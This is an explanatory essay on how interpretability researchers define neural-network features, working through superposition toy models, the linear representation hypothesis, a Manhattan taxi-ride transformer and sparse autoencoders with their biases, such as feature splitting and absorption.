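# What Counts as a Feature in Neural Network Interpretability, and Whether Belief States or Other Geometric Objects Could Replace It

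## What researchers have meant by a feature

A feature is a basic element researchers use to describe what a neural network represents or computes. A vision model might have a feature for curved edges, and a language model might have one for French text. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, use the word widely but have no agreed definition of it. Some mean a property of the input. Others mean a single unit of the network, a direction in the space of its activations, or a variable in the algorithm it runs. These definitions can pick out different things even in the same network.

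Researchers need some such unit because training adjusts a network's millions or billions of parameters automatically until the outputs are good, and nobody writes down what the parameters do. Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, likened the result to a compiled computer program. In this analogy, the parameters correspond to the program's binary code, the numbers that the network computes while running correspond to its memory, and features correspond to its variables. Checking every possible input to a program is infeasible, because the number of inputs grows exponentially with their size. The code is a much shorter description of what the program does, but to understand it a reader must know which part of memory holds each variable and what that variable stands for.

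### Activations, neurons and directions

Most language models are transformers, which read text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass it through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, the network computes a list of numbers, often thousands of them, called an activation. Researchers treat an activation as a point in a space with one dimension per number.

Many of the activations that researchers study belong to the residual stream, a running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream h after layer ℓ as

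h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Here Attn is the attention step, which moves information between token positions, and h′ is the stream after attention adds its output. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which consists of neurons, then transforms each position separately. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream's entries, adds a constant and applies a nonlinear function. The classic choice, ReLU, replaces negative totals with zero. The neuron then multiplies the result by its output weights and adds it to the stream.

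A direction is a fixed vector in activation space. If the direction has length 1, we can calculate how far an activation extends along it by multiplying the corresponding entries of the two vectors and adding the products. For example, suppose a stream has only two dimensions and the direction φ = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, represents French text. The activation (2, 1) has a value of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 along φ. The value depends on both entries, so the activation (−2, 4) can have the same value, 0.6 × (−2) + 0.8 × 4 = 2.

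To get more French, a researcher can add 3φ = (1.8, 2.4) to the activation while the network runs. This moves the activation from (2, 1) to (3.8, 3.4) and raises the reading along φ from 2 to 5. The reading along the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6) stays at −1, so the edit doesn't change whatever that direction represents. As a side effect, the edit does change readings along directions at an oblique angle to φ, such as (1, 0), where the reading rises from 2 to 3.8.

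Changing an activation like this to see how the output changes is called steering. Researchers often find φ with a probe, a simple model, usually linear, that learns from labelled examples to read a known quantity out of activations. Bereska and Gavves (2024) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* that a good score may reflect what the probe itself has learned. Even a sound score shows only that the activations contain the information, not that the network uses it.

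An activation's position in the network determines whether its individual entries mean anything. Inside an MLP, the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which distinguishes the neuron axes from all other directions. The residual stream has no operation that singles out its axes in this way. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) illustrate this with word embeddings, the vectors that represent words at the input. If all the embeddings are multiplied by a random invertible matrix and the weights that follow undo the multiplication, the model behaves exactly as before, though every entry is different.

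### The competing definitions

Six definitions are in use. They run roughly from what a person sees in the input to what the network does with it.

1. A human-recognisable property of the input. This is what Olah calls the easy answer: a meaningful property that people can put into words and that the network encodes as a direction. An example is the car detector in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Olah finds the definition unsatisfactory because it rules out features that humans do not understand.
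2. Whatever a sufficiently large network would give its own neuron. Elhage and colleagues wrote with this definition in mind, while warning against settling on any definition too early. A detector for floppy ears might have to share neurons with other detectors in a small vision model and get one to itself in a bigger model. The trouble is that nobody has the ideal network to check against, and the definition gives no reason why it would spend a neuron on floppy ears and not simply on ears.
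3. A direction in activation space. Bereska and Gavves state the idea in its bare form: features are directions, that is, linear combinations of neurons. The standard example comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen", as if gender and royalty each had a direction.
4. An element of a learned dictionary. A sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned set, supplies the candidates. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models into Understandable Components* gives the name "features" to the patterns of neuron activation found this way. One neuron in a small language model was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The hope is for a dictionary with a separate element for Korean.
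5. A property that the model represents and that a researcher can manipulate to change behaviour. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and has a causal bearing on its expression. Their example is a residual-stream direction that steers a language model towards or away from refusing requests. The structure may also be a curve or a surface.
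6. A primitive of the algorithm that the network runs. Smith (2024), in *The Strong Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong*, considers features in this sense, as computational intermediates. An example is the set of sines and cosines that a small network computes in order to add numbers on a clock face.

Some researchers use the term more loosely. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call any subspace of a representation a feature and use experiments to determine whether it means anything. Others go further and count any function of the input as a feature. Olah objects that, by this definition, a "car and cat detector" is as good a feature as a car detector, even though only the car detector seems to track something real.

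In practice, people switch between these meanings. When asked for a definition, interpretability researchers tend to say that features are the primitives of the network's algorithm. When they report results, they mostly mean salient properties that the model represents and that respond to manipulation, such as the language of a text. Much theoretical work defines the features in advance. Elhage and colleagues, for example, feed their toy network a list of numbers and stipulate that each number is a feature. The available tools also shape how researchers use the term. Shone and Dunlap (2026) observe in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that most current tools build on learned features, residual-stream directions or separate models that describe activations in words, rather than on neurons.

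### The linear representation hypothesis

To say that features are directions could be a mere choice of words. The linear representation hypothesis turns it into a claim that might be false: that networks encode concepts as directions whose contributions add up. In symbols,

h(x) ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

where each φ is a fixed direction and each α says how strongly its concept is present in the input x. In the weak form of the hypothesis some concepts work like this. In the strong form all of them do. The list of directions may be longer than the number of dimensions, if the network tolerates directions that are not quite perpendicular (superposition).

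Under this formula, concepts combine by addition, so feedback in an informal style is represented as the sum of a feedback vector and an informality vector. The length of each vector represents the concept's intensity, so a doubtful reference to Monday should produce a shorter vector in the Monday direction than a clear one. Only the step from features to activations has to be linear, so a feature can still be a very complicated function of the input.

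The evidence for the weak form is good. Linear probes succeed on many models and concepts, and adding a single vector often changes behaviour in the intended way. Elhage and colleagues also give a reason to expect it. The vast majority of a network's arithmetic is matrix multiplication, and information represented as directions is the easiest to extract with such operations.

The hypothesis is hard to test, though, because the result depends on which concepts researchers look for. Bereska and Gavves describe a GPT model trained on the board game Othello. Researchers could at first recover the board only with a nonlinear probe, which seemed to be evidence against linearity. They had looked for black and white pieces on each square. When others later looked for the player's own pieces and the opponent's, a linear probe was enough. A failed linear probe is therefore weak evidence against the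 hypothesis, and the strong form is hard to refute, because a linear probe may succeed with a better choice of concepts.

Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested the two commitments directly in ordinary language models. In one experiment, Hewitt produced a single vector that steered for four different tasks depending on the strength at which it was added, so its length did not act as intensity. In another, Hewitt produced two vectors that each steered for a separate task but, when summed, steered for an unrelated third, so addition did not combine the concepts.

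One could object that these vectors are artificial, because an optimiser searched for them and the network may never produce anything like them on its own. Hewitt replies that averages of activations and dictionary elements are no more natural, and invites anyone who disagrees to define naturalness. That seems a fair challenge, but it does not show that the network's own representations break the rules, and Hewitt grants that some directions may be truly linear. The weak form therefore isn't refuted, but researchers have less reason to conclude from successful steering that they have found a feature with a fixed meaning.

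### From memorisation to primitives

Even if a network represented everything linearly, there would be more than one way to list its features. Suppose a network takes in twenty pictures, each of a red or blue egg or cube, and outputs the object's name. At one layer it represents colour on one axis (+1 for red, −1 for blue) and shape on another (+1 for egg, −1 for cube), so a red egg is at (1, 1) and a blue cube at (−1, −1). The natural count is two features, colour and shape. But one could just as well count four, one for each corner of the square, and describe the red egg as one unit of "red egg" and none of the other three. One could even give each of the twenty pictures its own feature.

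All three descriptions reproduce the network's answers on those pictures. The two-feature version is shorter than the four-feature version but has more features active at a time. It helps to think of all three descriptions as points on a spectrum from pure memorisation, through case analysis, to the true computational primitives.

Descriptions at the lower end can still be useful. Software testers routinely divide inputs into classes that a program should treat alike and then check each class. An interpretability researcher who confirms that a network handles all red eggs the same way has likewise reduced the amount of testing needed. Some knowledge, such as celebrities' birth dates, is probably memorised, and one feature per fact may be the right level of detail for it. Lower-end descriptions are less useful for extrapolation. If the network really computes colour separately, the edit that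 turns a red egg into a blue one should also turn a red cube into a blue one. The four-object description doesn't include colour as something that can be edited, so it provides no reason to expect this.

Getting all the way to the primitives is hard even in tiny networks. The best-studied case is modular addition, in which a network receives two numbers a and b and returns their sum on a clock face with p hours. Neel Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered such a network in 2023. It represents each number by sines and cosines at a few frequencies ω, and it needs products of these, because

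cos ω(a + b) = cos ωa · cos ωb − sin ωa · sin ωb

The MLP must multiply using only weighted sums and ReLU. The team ran every possible input and found that products described the MLP's behaviour well, but did not explain how the MLP computed those products. One team member later proposed a mechanism based on the identity uv = (u + v)²/4 − (u − v)²/4, in which the network approximates each square with straight-line segments. *Modular Addition Without Black-boxes* later found that the MLP approximates a trigonometric integral, with each neuron supplying one slice of the area under a curve.

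Both revisions kept the sines and cosines at the input but changed the step between them and the answer, first from products to squares and then to slices of an integral. The first account had passed a check on every possible input, which is the most that the memorisation end of the spectrum can provide, but the MLP's own primitives were still unknown. Almost all confident claims to have found true primitives come from toy networks like this one, trained on algorithmic tasks.

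### Tests for a definition

A good definition should either pick out one decomposition or make clear that several will do. Arithmetic alone can't settle which decomposition to use. The activation (2, 1) from the French example equals two units of φ minus one of its perpendicular partner, but it also equals two units of the first axis plus one of the second. Bereska and Gavves try to make the decomposition unique by requiring that a feature cannot split into simpler independent factors. Under this rule, "red egg" is replaced by "red" and "egg", provided the data contain blue eggs and red cubes. Two things that always change together cannot be separated using the data. Joshi and colleagues give the example of sentiment and topic, and cite mathematical results showing that no unsupervised method can recover the underlying variables without extra assumptions. Even if every element of a dictionary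 makes sense to a reader, it may still be one of many possible dictionaries.

The units should also predict something that researchers did not use to find them. Joshi and colleagues note that automated labelling can score well even on random structure, so a plausible label is not enough. New inputs and new edits are better tests, such as trying the colour change for eggs on cubes.

Intervening on the unit should have the effect its label describes. Joshi and colleagues use refusal to show what each kind of evidence supports. If activations at some layer predict whether a chatbot will refuse, that shows only that refusal can be decoded there. If replacing those activations changes the refusal rate, the layer influences refusal under the conditions of the experiment. This doesn't show that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the edit will work on a new jailbreak (a prompt designed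 to get around the model's refusals). Barez and colleagues add that even when a direction steers refusal, the model may have other, undiscovered structures for it. Hewitt's four-task vector suggests a stricter test, in which the label has to hold at every intervention strength a researcher might use.

Finally, the definitions differ in whether a human must supply the label. A human-recognisable property needs a human label, but an algorithmic primitive does not. Smith points out that the strong linear hypothesis could be true even if many of the basic variables matched no concept that people find interpretable. Barez and colleagues allow concepts that have no natural human description, yet introduce features as representations of human-interpretable ones. If a unit has no label, researchers who edit it have no stated meaning to check the result against, so they need another way to specify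 what the network's internal values should be. In modular addition, they can use trigonometry. For networks that predict sequences, one candidate is the belief state, the probabilities that an ideal predictor would hold at each step.

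## A neuron for cats and cars, and the theory of superposition

The simplest place to look for a feature is in a single neuron, and sometimes this works. InceptionV1, the image classifier with the car detector, also has neurons that each respond to curves at a particular orientation. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) offered seven kinds of evidence that these neurons detect curves. For example, as they rotated images, the response passed from one curve neuron to the next. They also set the weights of a curve detector by hand and got much the same behaviour.

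Some other neurons in the same network are harder to describe because they are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Neuron 4e:55, for example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues examined it using feature visualisation, which adjusts an image step by step until a neuron responds strongly. The resulting images contained eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a shared property. They therefore rejected the explanation that the neuron detects something cat faces and car fronts have in common, such as headlights that resemble eyes.

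Neurons with several meanings make a network's weights hard to read. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the weight between them stands for 25 possible connections that can't be considered separately.

One layer of InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars by looking for wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. The next layer has no pure car neuron. It spreads the information about cars over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, but a weighted combination of those neurons can still pick out cars. Olah and colleagues therefore proposed that features are directions, with the single neuron as a special case. They called this sharing of neurons superposition. They suggested that it lets the network use fewer neurons, and that later layers can still separate dogs from cars as long as the two rarely appear together.

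Polysemantic neurons alone don't prove that a network has more features than dimensions, though. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a rotation is enough to produce them. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, whose directions are perpendicular to each other but at 45 degrees to the neuron axes. Both neurons respond to both features, even though each feature has its own dimension. A 2026 reanalysis of InceptionV1 likewise attributes the model's polysemantic neurons to its architecture, not superposition. To test whether networks can store more features than they have dimensions, researchers needed a network whose features they already knew.

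### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues built such a network, the toy model in which every input number counts as a feature. The input x has n numbers. Each x_i is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The model squeezes x into a hidden layer of only m numbers and then tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of W, written W_i, is the direction that represents feature i in the hidden layer. Multiplying h by Wᵀ reads each feature back by measuring how far h extends along its direction. If W_i and W_j are not perpendicular, some of feature j leaks into the reading for feature i. This leakage, called interference, is proportional to W_i · W_j. The bias vector b adds a constant to each reading before the ReLU.

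Training minimises the squared error, weighted by an importance I_i for each feature:

L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

Without the ReLU, the loss behaves roughly like the sum of two terms:

Σ_i I_i (1 − ‖W_i‖²)² + Σ_(i≠j) I_j (W_j · W_i)²

Storing a feature at full length shrinks the first term, and overlap between directions increases the second. In this linear model, the benefit of storing extra features never exceeds the loss from interference, so the best solution gives the m most important features perpendicular directions and drops the others. Adding a ReLU makes storing extra features more favorable because it removes negative interference when only one feature is active.

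The effect is easiest to see with two features and one hidden dimension. The model can keep only feature 1 (W = [1, 0]), keep only feature 2 (W = [0, 1]), or store both in opposite directions (W = [1, −1]). If it stores both, h = x₁ − x₂, so a positive h means feature 1 is active and a negative h means feature 2 is. The model then recovers both values exactly unless both features are active, in which case each recovered value is too low by the smaller of the two.

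Let p = 1 − S be the probability that a feature is active, and let feature 1 have importance 1 and feature 2 have importance I ≤ 1. If the biases are zero, the expected loss is Ip/3 for dropping feature 2 and (1 + I)p²/6 for storing both. The second expression contains p² because errors occur only when both features are active. Storing both is therefore better when p < 2I/(1 + I). For example, if feature 2 is a tenth as important as feature 1, storing both is better when each feature is active less than about 18% of the time.

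Elhage and colleagues trained models on features of varying importance and sparsity and found a sharp boundary between dropping a feature and storing it in superposition. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the case without biases exactly and found another solution, in which the model represents two features with the same direction and so cannot distinguish them. This solution may be the best one when both features are frequent and important.

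The ReLU is essential here because, as Shi and colleagues note, it recovers nearly all the variation in both features as they become sparser, while the best linear readout recovers only half.

### Five features in two dimensions

A model with five input features of varying importance and two hidden dimensions represents more of the features as its inputs become sparser. When all features are always active, it represents the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and does not represent the other three. At 80% sparsity, it represents the four most important features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represents all five, arranged as a pentagon. The pentagon is regular if the features are equally important and each is active 5% of the time.

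The five features, A to E, have directions of length 1 that point to the corners of a regular pentagon, in order. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and have a cosine of 0.309, while non-neighbouring directions are 144 degrees apart and have a cosine of −0.809. When only A is active, with value 1, the reading is 1 for A, 0.309 for B and E, and −0.809 for C and D. The ReLU sets the two negative readings to zero but leaves the false readings of 0.309 for B and E.

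A bias of −0.309 would remove those as well, but it would also lower the reading for A to 0.691. Longer directions can make up for this. If their squared length is 1.447 and the bias is −0.447, the reading for A is 1.447 − 0.447 = 1 and the reading for each of its neighbours is 0.447 − 0.447 = 0. But the correction is exact only when A is at full strength, and if A has value 0.5, the output is 0.276. Trained models use a slight negative bias and adjust the lengths to compensate.

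A more serious problem arises when two features are active together:

| Active features, each with value 1 | Readings for A, B, C, D, E (length 1, no bias) | Output with squared length 1.447, bias −0.447 and ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809, 0.309 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 1.309, 1.309, −0.5, −1.618, −0.5 | 1.447, 1.447, 0, 0, 0 |
| A and C | 0.191, 0.618, 0.191, −0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0.447, 0, 0, 0 |

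When neighbours A and B are both active, the model identifies them correctly but overestimates their values. When A and C are both active, it misses both and outputs B, which is absent. No readout could fix this, because A and C together put the hidden layer at exactly the same point as B alone with value 0.618.

This is why sparsity matters. If each of the five features is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active on only 2.3% of inputs. If each is active half the time, that happens on 81% of inputs, and the pentagon arrangement would produce errors on most inputs.

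In larger toy models, features form other regular shapes, such as triangles and tetrahedra. Elhage and colleagues suspected that this geometry was partly peculiar to their set-up, but were more confident that polysemantic neurons would generalise. To study them, they trained a version with a ReLU on the hidden layer too, so that the hidden units were real neurons, and had it compute the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons. Each neuron represented one feature when inputs were dense, but neurons began to share features as inputs became sparser. Many had a large weight for one feature and smaller weights for others, so their strongest activations seemed to represent a single feature, while their weaker ones represented a mixture. Researchers had already seen this pattern in language models.

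### Features that the experimenter supplies

In all these experiments, the experimenter chooses the features, which are the coordinates of x. Elhage and colleagues explain that they had no ground truth for the features of real networks, so they generated synthetic data to stand in for the neurons of the ideal larger network in their definition. The toy model therefore shows how a network would store a given list of features, but not which features belong on the list. If an experimenter decides that x₁ means "cat or car", and this coordinate is sparse and important enough, training will give it a direction like any other, whether or not "car" would have been a better choice.

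One could reply that sparsity provides a way to choose. Suppose cats and cars each appear in 5% of images, independently. Then the coordinates "cat" and "car" are each nonzero in 5% of images, while "cat plus car" and "cat minus car", which contain the same information, are each nonzero in nearly 10%. Someone looking for the sparsest description will therefore choose "cat" and "car".

This seems right, but it assumes that the true features are sparse, and Elhage and colleagues built that sparsity into the data. It can also favour the wrong description. In the earlier example of coloured eggs and cubes, it would lead us to choose "red egg" over "red" plus "egg", even if the network computes colour and shape separately.

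The toy data also mostly treat features as independent, whereas real features tend to occur together. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained similar models on Wikipedia passages, with each passage represented by which of 10,000 common words it contained. The researchers again supplied the features, but the correlations came from real text. When "Beatles" was the only word in the input, the model hardly reconstructed it. In 81% of the test passages containing "Beatles", the model reconstructed the word better with the surrounding words than without them, because related words raised the model's output for "Beatles". Interference can therefore be useful, whereas in the standard toy picture it is mostly noise for the ReLU to remove. The angles between directions may also carry meaning.

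### Interference in trained models

Language models have reason to use superposition. Many have vocabularies of more than 50,000 tokens and at most a few thousand dimensions to represent them in. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) used a variant of the toy model to predict how this should affect a model's loss. When many directions share m dimensions, their typical squared overlap is proportional to 1/m. If this overlap is the main source of error, doubling the model's width, m, should roughly halve the loss. Liu and colleagues found this relationship, and strong overlap between token directions, in four families of open language models. This is good evidence that token representations are crowded. But the analysis treats tokens as the features, and a relationship between width and loss can't show that interference caused any particular mistake.

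Keyon Vafa and colleagues ran a more direct test in 2024 by training transformers on taxi rides through Manhattan. Each ride was a sequence of tokens for the origin, the destination and the turns, and the model had to predict the next turn. Their most accurate model chose legal turns 99% of the time, but the street map they reconstructed from its outputs was tangled. They concluded that the model was very far from recovering the real map.

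Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internals of this model, which they call TaxiGPT. It has 48 layers and a residual stream of 1,600 dimensions. For each intersection, they averaged the model's activations when the taxi was there and subtracted the overall average, to get 4,516 directions. At layer 18, they used these to identify the taxi's position on new rides with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections.

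They also checked that the model uses the directions. They took rides that were one move from their goal, subtracted the direction for the taxi's current intersection and added the direction for a different intersection that was also one move from the goal. In 93% of 200 test scenes, the model then chose the right move for the new position. It chose that move in 8% of scenes when the edit used random intersection directions, and never without an edit. A separate probe predicted with 89% accuracy which intersection a legal move would lead to. TaxiGPT had therefore learned a good map, despite its tangled outputs.

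The map is tightly packed. About 90% of the variation among the 4,516 directions lies in just 244 dimensions, and the average angle between a direction and its nearest neighbour is 48.1 degrees. Directions for intersections with the same legal moves also tend to cluster. When Beckmann and colleagues sorted the intersections into 104 groups by legal moves, 91% of the directions were closer to their own group's average than to any other group's. In the toy model, features that never occur together tend to point in opposite directions. TaxiGPT often places intersections close together, even though a taxi is never at two of them at once. The difference probably comes from the training objective. Training penalizes the toy model for every misread feature but penalizes TaxiGPT only for wrong predictions, so confusing two intersections with the same legal moves raises its loss only a little.

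Errors appear on rides that are unlike the training data. Typical training rides start 9 moves from their goal. In the stress test, which is the basis of the tangled map, the median distance is 32 moves, and the model makes an illegal move on 8.5% of rides. Late in a long ride with the goal still far away, the signal for the true intersection weakens and the noise along other position directions matters more. Beckmann and colleagues sorted the illegal moves by what had gone wrong just beforehand. For each type, they also removed the position noise, leaving the signal for the true intersection intact, and measured how much of the probability on illegal moves disappeared:

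| Type of failure | Share of illegal moves | What happens | Illegal-move probability removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal slip | 25% | An overlapping wrong intersection becomes the most active | 80% |
| Silent slip | 24% | The true intersection is still the most active, but others leak illegal moves into the prediction | 90% |
| Full corruption | 29% | The most active intersection has almost no overlap with the true one | 63% |
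| Give-up slip | 16% | A signal to stop the ride is active and the position is noisy | 74% |

Almost all the remaining cases were unlucky random draws from predictions that were nearly correct. Beckmann and colleagues also strengthened the correct position signal after every move, which raised the share of stress rides without an illegal move from 91.5% to 97.3%. The rest of the model could therefore still use its map when the position signal was clear.

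These interventions are strong evidence that a noisy position signal causes the illegal moves. The evidence that superposition is responsible is strongest for fatal and silent slips, which together make up about half of all slips. In full corruption, the wrong intersection barely overlaps with the true one, and Beckmann and colleagues say that the signal has left the superposition regime. The amount of packing also doesn't predict the errors very well. A narrower model with 384 dimensions had an almost identical average angle between nearest neighbours, 47.1 degrees, but slipped only a third as often and completed 96.7% of its stress rides without an illegal move.

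It is also unclear whether the map contains 4,516 features. Beckmann and colleagues took the intersections from the street plan, much as Elhage and colleagues took their features from the input. The edits show that the resulting directions affect behaviour, but they may not be the smallest useful units. A probe fitted to 80% of the intersection directions predicted the latitude and longitude of the other 20% almost perfectly, and another did the same for their legal moves. The directions thus seem to share components for place and for legal moves, just as "red egg" and "red cube" share a colour. If so, part of what looks like thousands of features crowded into 244 dimensions may be a smaller number of features in many combinations. The street plan suggests candidate features for TaxiGPT, but researchers have no such list for ordinary text and must look for directions without knowing in advance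 what they stand for.

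## What sparse autoencoders count as a feature

Sparse autoencoders have been a leading tool for finding such directions since 2023. Each learns a dictionary of them from the activations at one layer of a language model. Calling the dictionary's entries "latents" rather than "features" leaves open whether the language model itself uses them.

### How the method works

A sparse autoencoder turns an activation x into a longer list f, with one entry for each latent, and then tries to rebuild x from f:

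f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. Each latent works like an MLP neuron, computing a weighted sum of the entries of x and applying a nonlinear function σ, which sets most of these sums to zero. The resulting sparse code, f, often has 16 to 64 times as many entries as x, but only a few dozen or a few hundred are above zero for any one input.

The second line is the decoder. Column i of W_dec is the direction of latent i. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's activation, adds up the results and adds a constant. This is the sum α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … from the linear representation hypothesis, except that training now chooses the φs. It does so by minimising

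L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises codes that are not sparse, and in early versions S(f) was the sum of all the latents' activations. λ sets how much extra error to accept for a sparser code. Without the penalty, an autoencoder with so many latents could copy x perfectly in endless ways, and we would learn nothing from its directions. Researchers also fix the length of every direction at 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty without increasing the error, by making the directions longer and the activations smaller.

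Later versions produce sparsity in other ways. A TopK autoencoder keeps the k largest activations for each input and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no sparsity penalty. A JumpReLU autoencoder learns a threshold for each latent and zeroes any activation below it.

Most dictionaries have too many latents for people to label, so a language model usually labels them. It reads passages on which a latent is active and writes a description. A language model then uses the description to predict where the latent will be active in other passages, and the accuracy of these predictions is the latent's interpretability score.

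Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, and Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, brought the method to prominence in 2023. Both teams worked with small transformers and found latents for, among other things, DNA sequences and legal terminology. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) identify two claims by Bricken's team as the basis of a lot of later work at Anthropic. The claims are that the latents are interpretable even though they are "effectively invisible in the neuron basis", and that researchers can steer a model with them.

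More ambitiously, researchers hoped to list all of a model's features. Bricken's team conjectured that a big enough dictionary might contain a model's "true features", and Elhage and colleagues had already written about a way to "identify and enumerate over all features in a model". With such a list, researchers might be able to check that a model will never lie. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) points out that these hopes seem to presuppose that a network has one correct decomposition and that sparse autoencoders can find it.

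In 2024, Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with dictionaries of up to 34 million latents, though the team thought a complete set would be orders of magnitude larger. One latent was active on the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers held another, for transit infrastructure, at five times its maximum activation, the model's advice on getting to a nearby grocery store changed from "Walk" to "Walk across the bridge".

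### Red cubes and blue eggs

The red and blue eggs and cubes from earlier show why a dictionary can work perfectly and still list the wrong units. This time each attribute has its own unit vector, r, b, c or e, perpendicular to the other three. The activation for a red cube is r + c, which has length √2 ≈ 1.41. We can describe these activations with a dictionary of attributes or with a dictionary of whole objects:

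| | Attribute dictionary | Object dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Directions | r, b, c, e | (r + c)/√2, (r + e)/√2, (b + c)/√2, (b + e)/√2 |
| Code for a red cube | "red" 1, "cube" 1 | "red cube" 1.41 |
| Active latents | 2 | 1 |
| Total activation | 2 | 1.41 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

Both dictionaries have four entries and rebuild every object exactly, so only the sparsity penalty distinguishes them. The penalty is 2λ for the attribute dictionary and 1.41λ for the object dictionary. In practice it also shrinks all the activations slightly, but this doesn't change the ranking. Training therefore favours the object dictionary. Because the loss doesn't depend on what the network's next layer does, this is true even if that layer reads colour and shape separately.

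A TopK autoencoder with k = 1 has the same bias, because a single attribute latent can reconstruct only half of the activation's squared length. With k = 2, both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly, so they have the same loss.

The choice of dictionary matters for combinations missing from the training data, such as blue eggs in this example. The attribute dictionary can still represent a blue egg as b + e. The object dictionary contains only the other three objects. A blue egg equals a blue cube plus a red egg minus a red cube, but latents cannot have negative activations. The closest possible reconstruction is therefore half a blue cube plus half a red egg, or (r + b + c + e)/2, which mixes red and blue equally, and cube and egg equally.

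Dictionary size matters too. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) gives a version of the example with three colours and three shapes, which has 6 attributes but 9 objects. With ten of each, there are 20 attributes and 100 objects. A dictionary of 20 latents has room for all the attributes but only a fifth of the objects, while a dictionary of 100 has room for every object. Enlarging a dictionary may therefore change the kind of unit it contains, although researchers had hoped it would only add missing ones.

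### What larger dictionaries add

Bricken's team had already seen latents split as dictionaries grew, and called this feature splitting. A small dictionary had one latent that was active on base64, a way of writing data as ordinary characters. A larger dictionary had three latents in its place, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text.

Splitting is harmless if the larger dictionary only describes the same things in more detail. To test this, Leask and colleagues trained eight dictionaries on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with sizes from 768 to 98,304 latents, and moved latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. A latent that improved the reconstruction carried information that the smaller dictionary had missed. If adding a latent made the reconstruction worse, it duplicated something the smaller dictionary already represented, and could instead replace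 the similar latents there.

They found many latents of both kinds. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, including one that was active on the phrase "make sure". The smallest dictionary had a squared error of 3.29 on inputs where this latent was active and 2.70 elsewhere. The larger dictionary's errors were 2.52 and 2.23, a gap about half as large. Small dictionaries therefore miss some of the information that larger ones capture.

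Larger dictionaries had a different problem. Some of their latents resembled several latents in a smaller dictionary, as a latent for "blue square" would resemble those for "blue" and "square". To break such latents into parts, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of one dictionary instead of on activations. This second autoencoder described each direction as a sum of about four "meta-latents" out of 2,304. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

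This is good evidence that many latents in large dictionaries are combinations, but it is less clear that their pieces are more fundamental. The meta-latents explained only 55% of the variation among the latents' directions, so they left much of "Einstein" unexplained. They also came from another sparse autoencoder, which has the same bias towards sparse descriptions. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete set of indivisible units, and they are unsure whether such units exist.

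### A latent for S that misses "short"

Sparsity can also keep a latent from activating on examples that clearly fit its label. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied latents for the first letter of a word in Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google. In one dictionary at layer 3, a latent was active on most tokens that start with S, but not on "short". Yet the model could spell "short", and a linear probe could read the word's first letter from the activations.

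Another latent, active on variants of the word "short", carried it instead. Its direction overlapped with the probe for S only about a fifth as much as the main latent's did. But on "short" it was about five times as active as the main latent usually was, so it contributed about as much along the probe's direction. Switching it off sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct letter. After Chanin and colleagues removed the S component from its direction, switching the latent off had little effect.

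This is called absorption, and the arithmetic is the same as for the red cube. If "short" and "starts with S" have perpendicular unit vectors, two separate latents need a total activation of 2 on the word "short", while a single latent that combines them needs 1.41, so the sparsity penalty favors the single latent. The dictionary still needs a general S latent for other words, but that latent doesn't activate on words like "short" that have a combined latent of their own.

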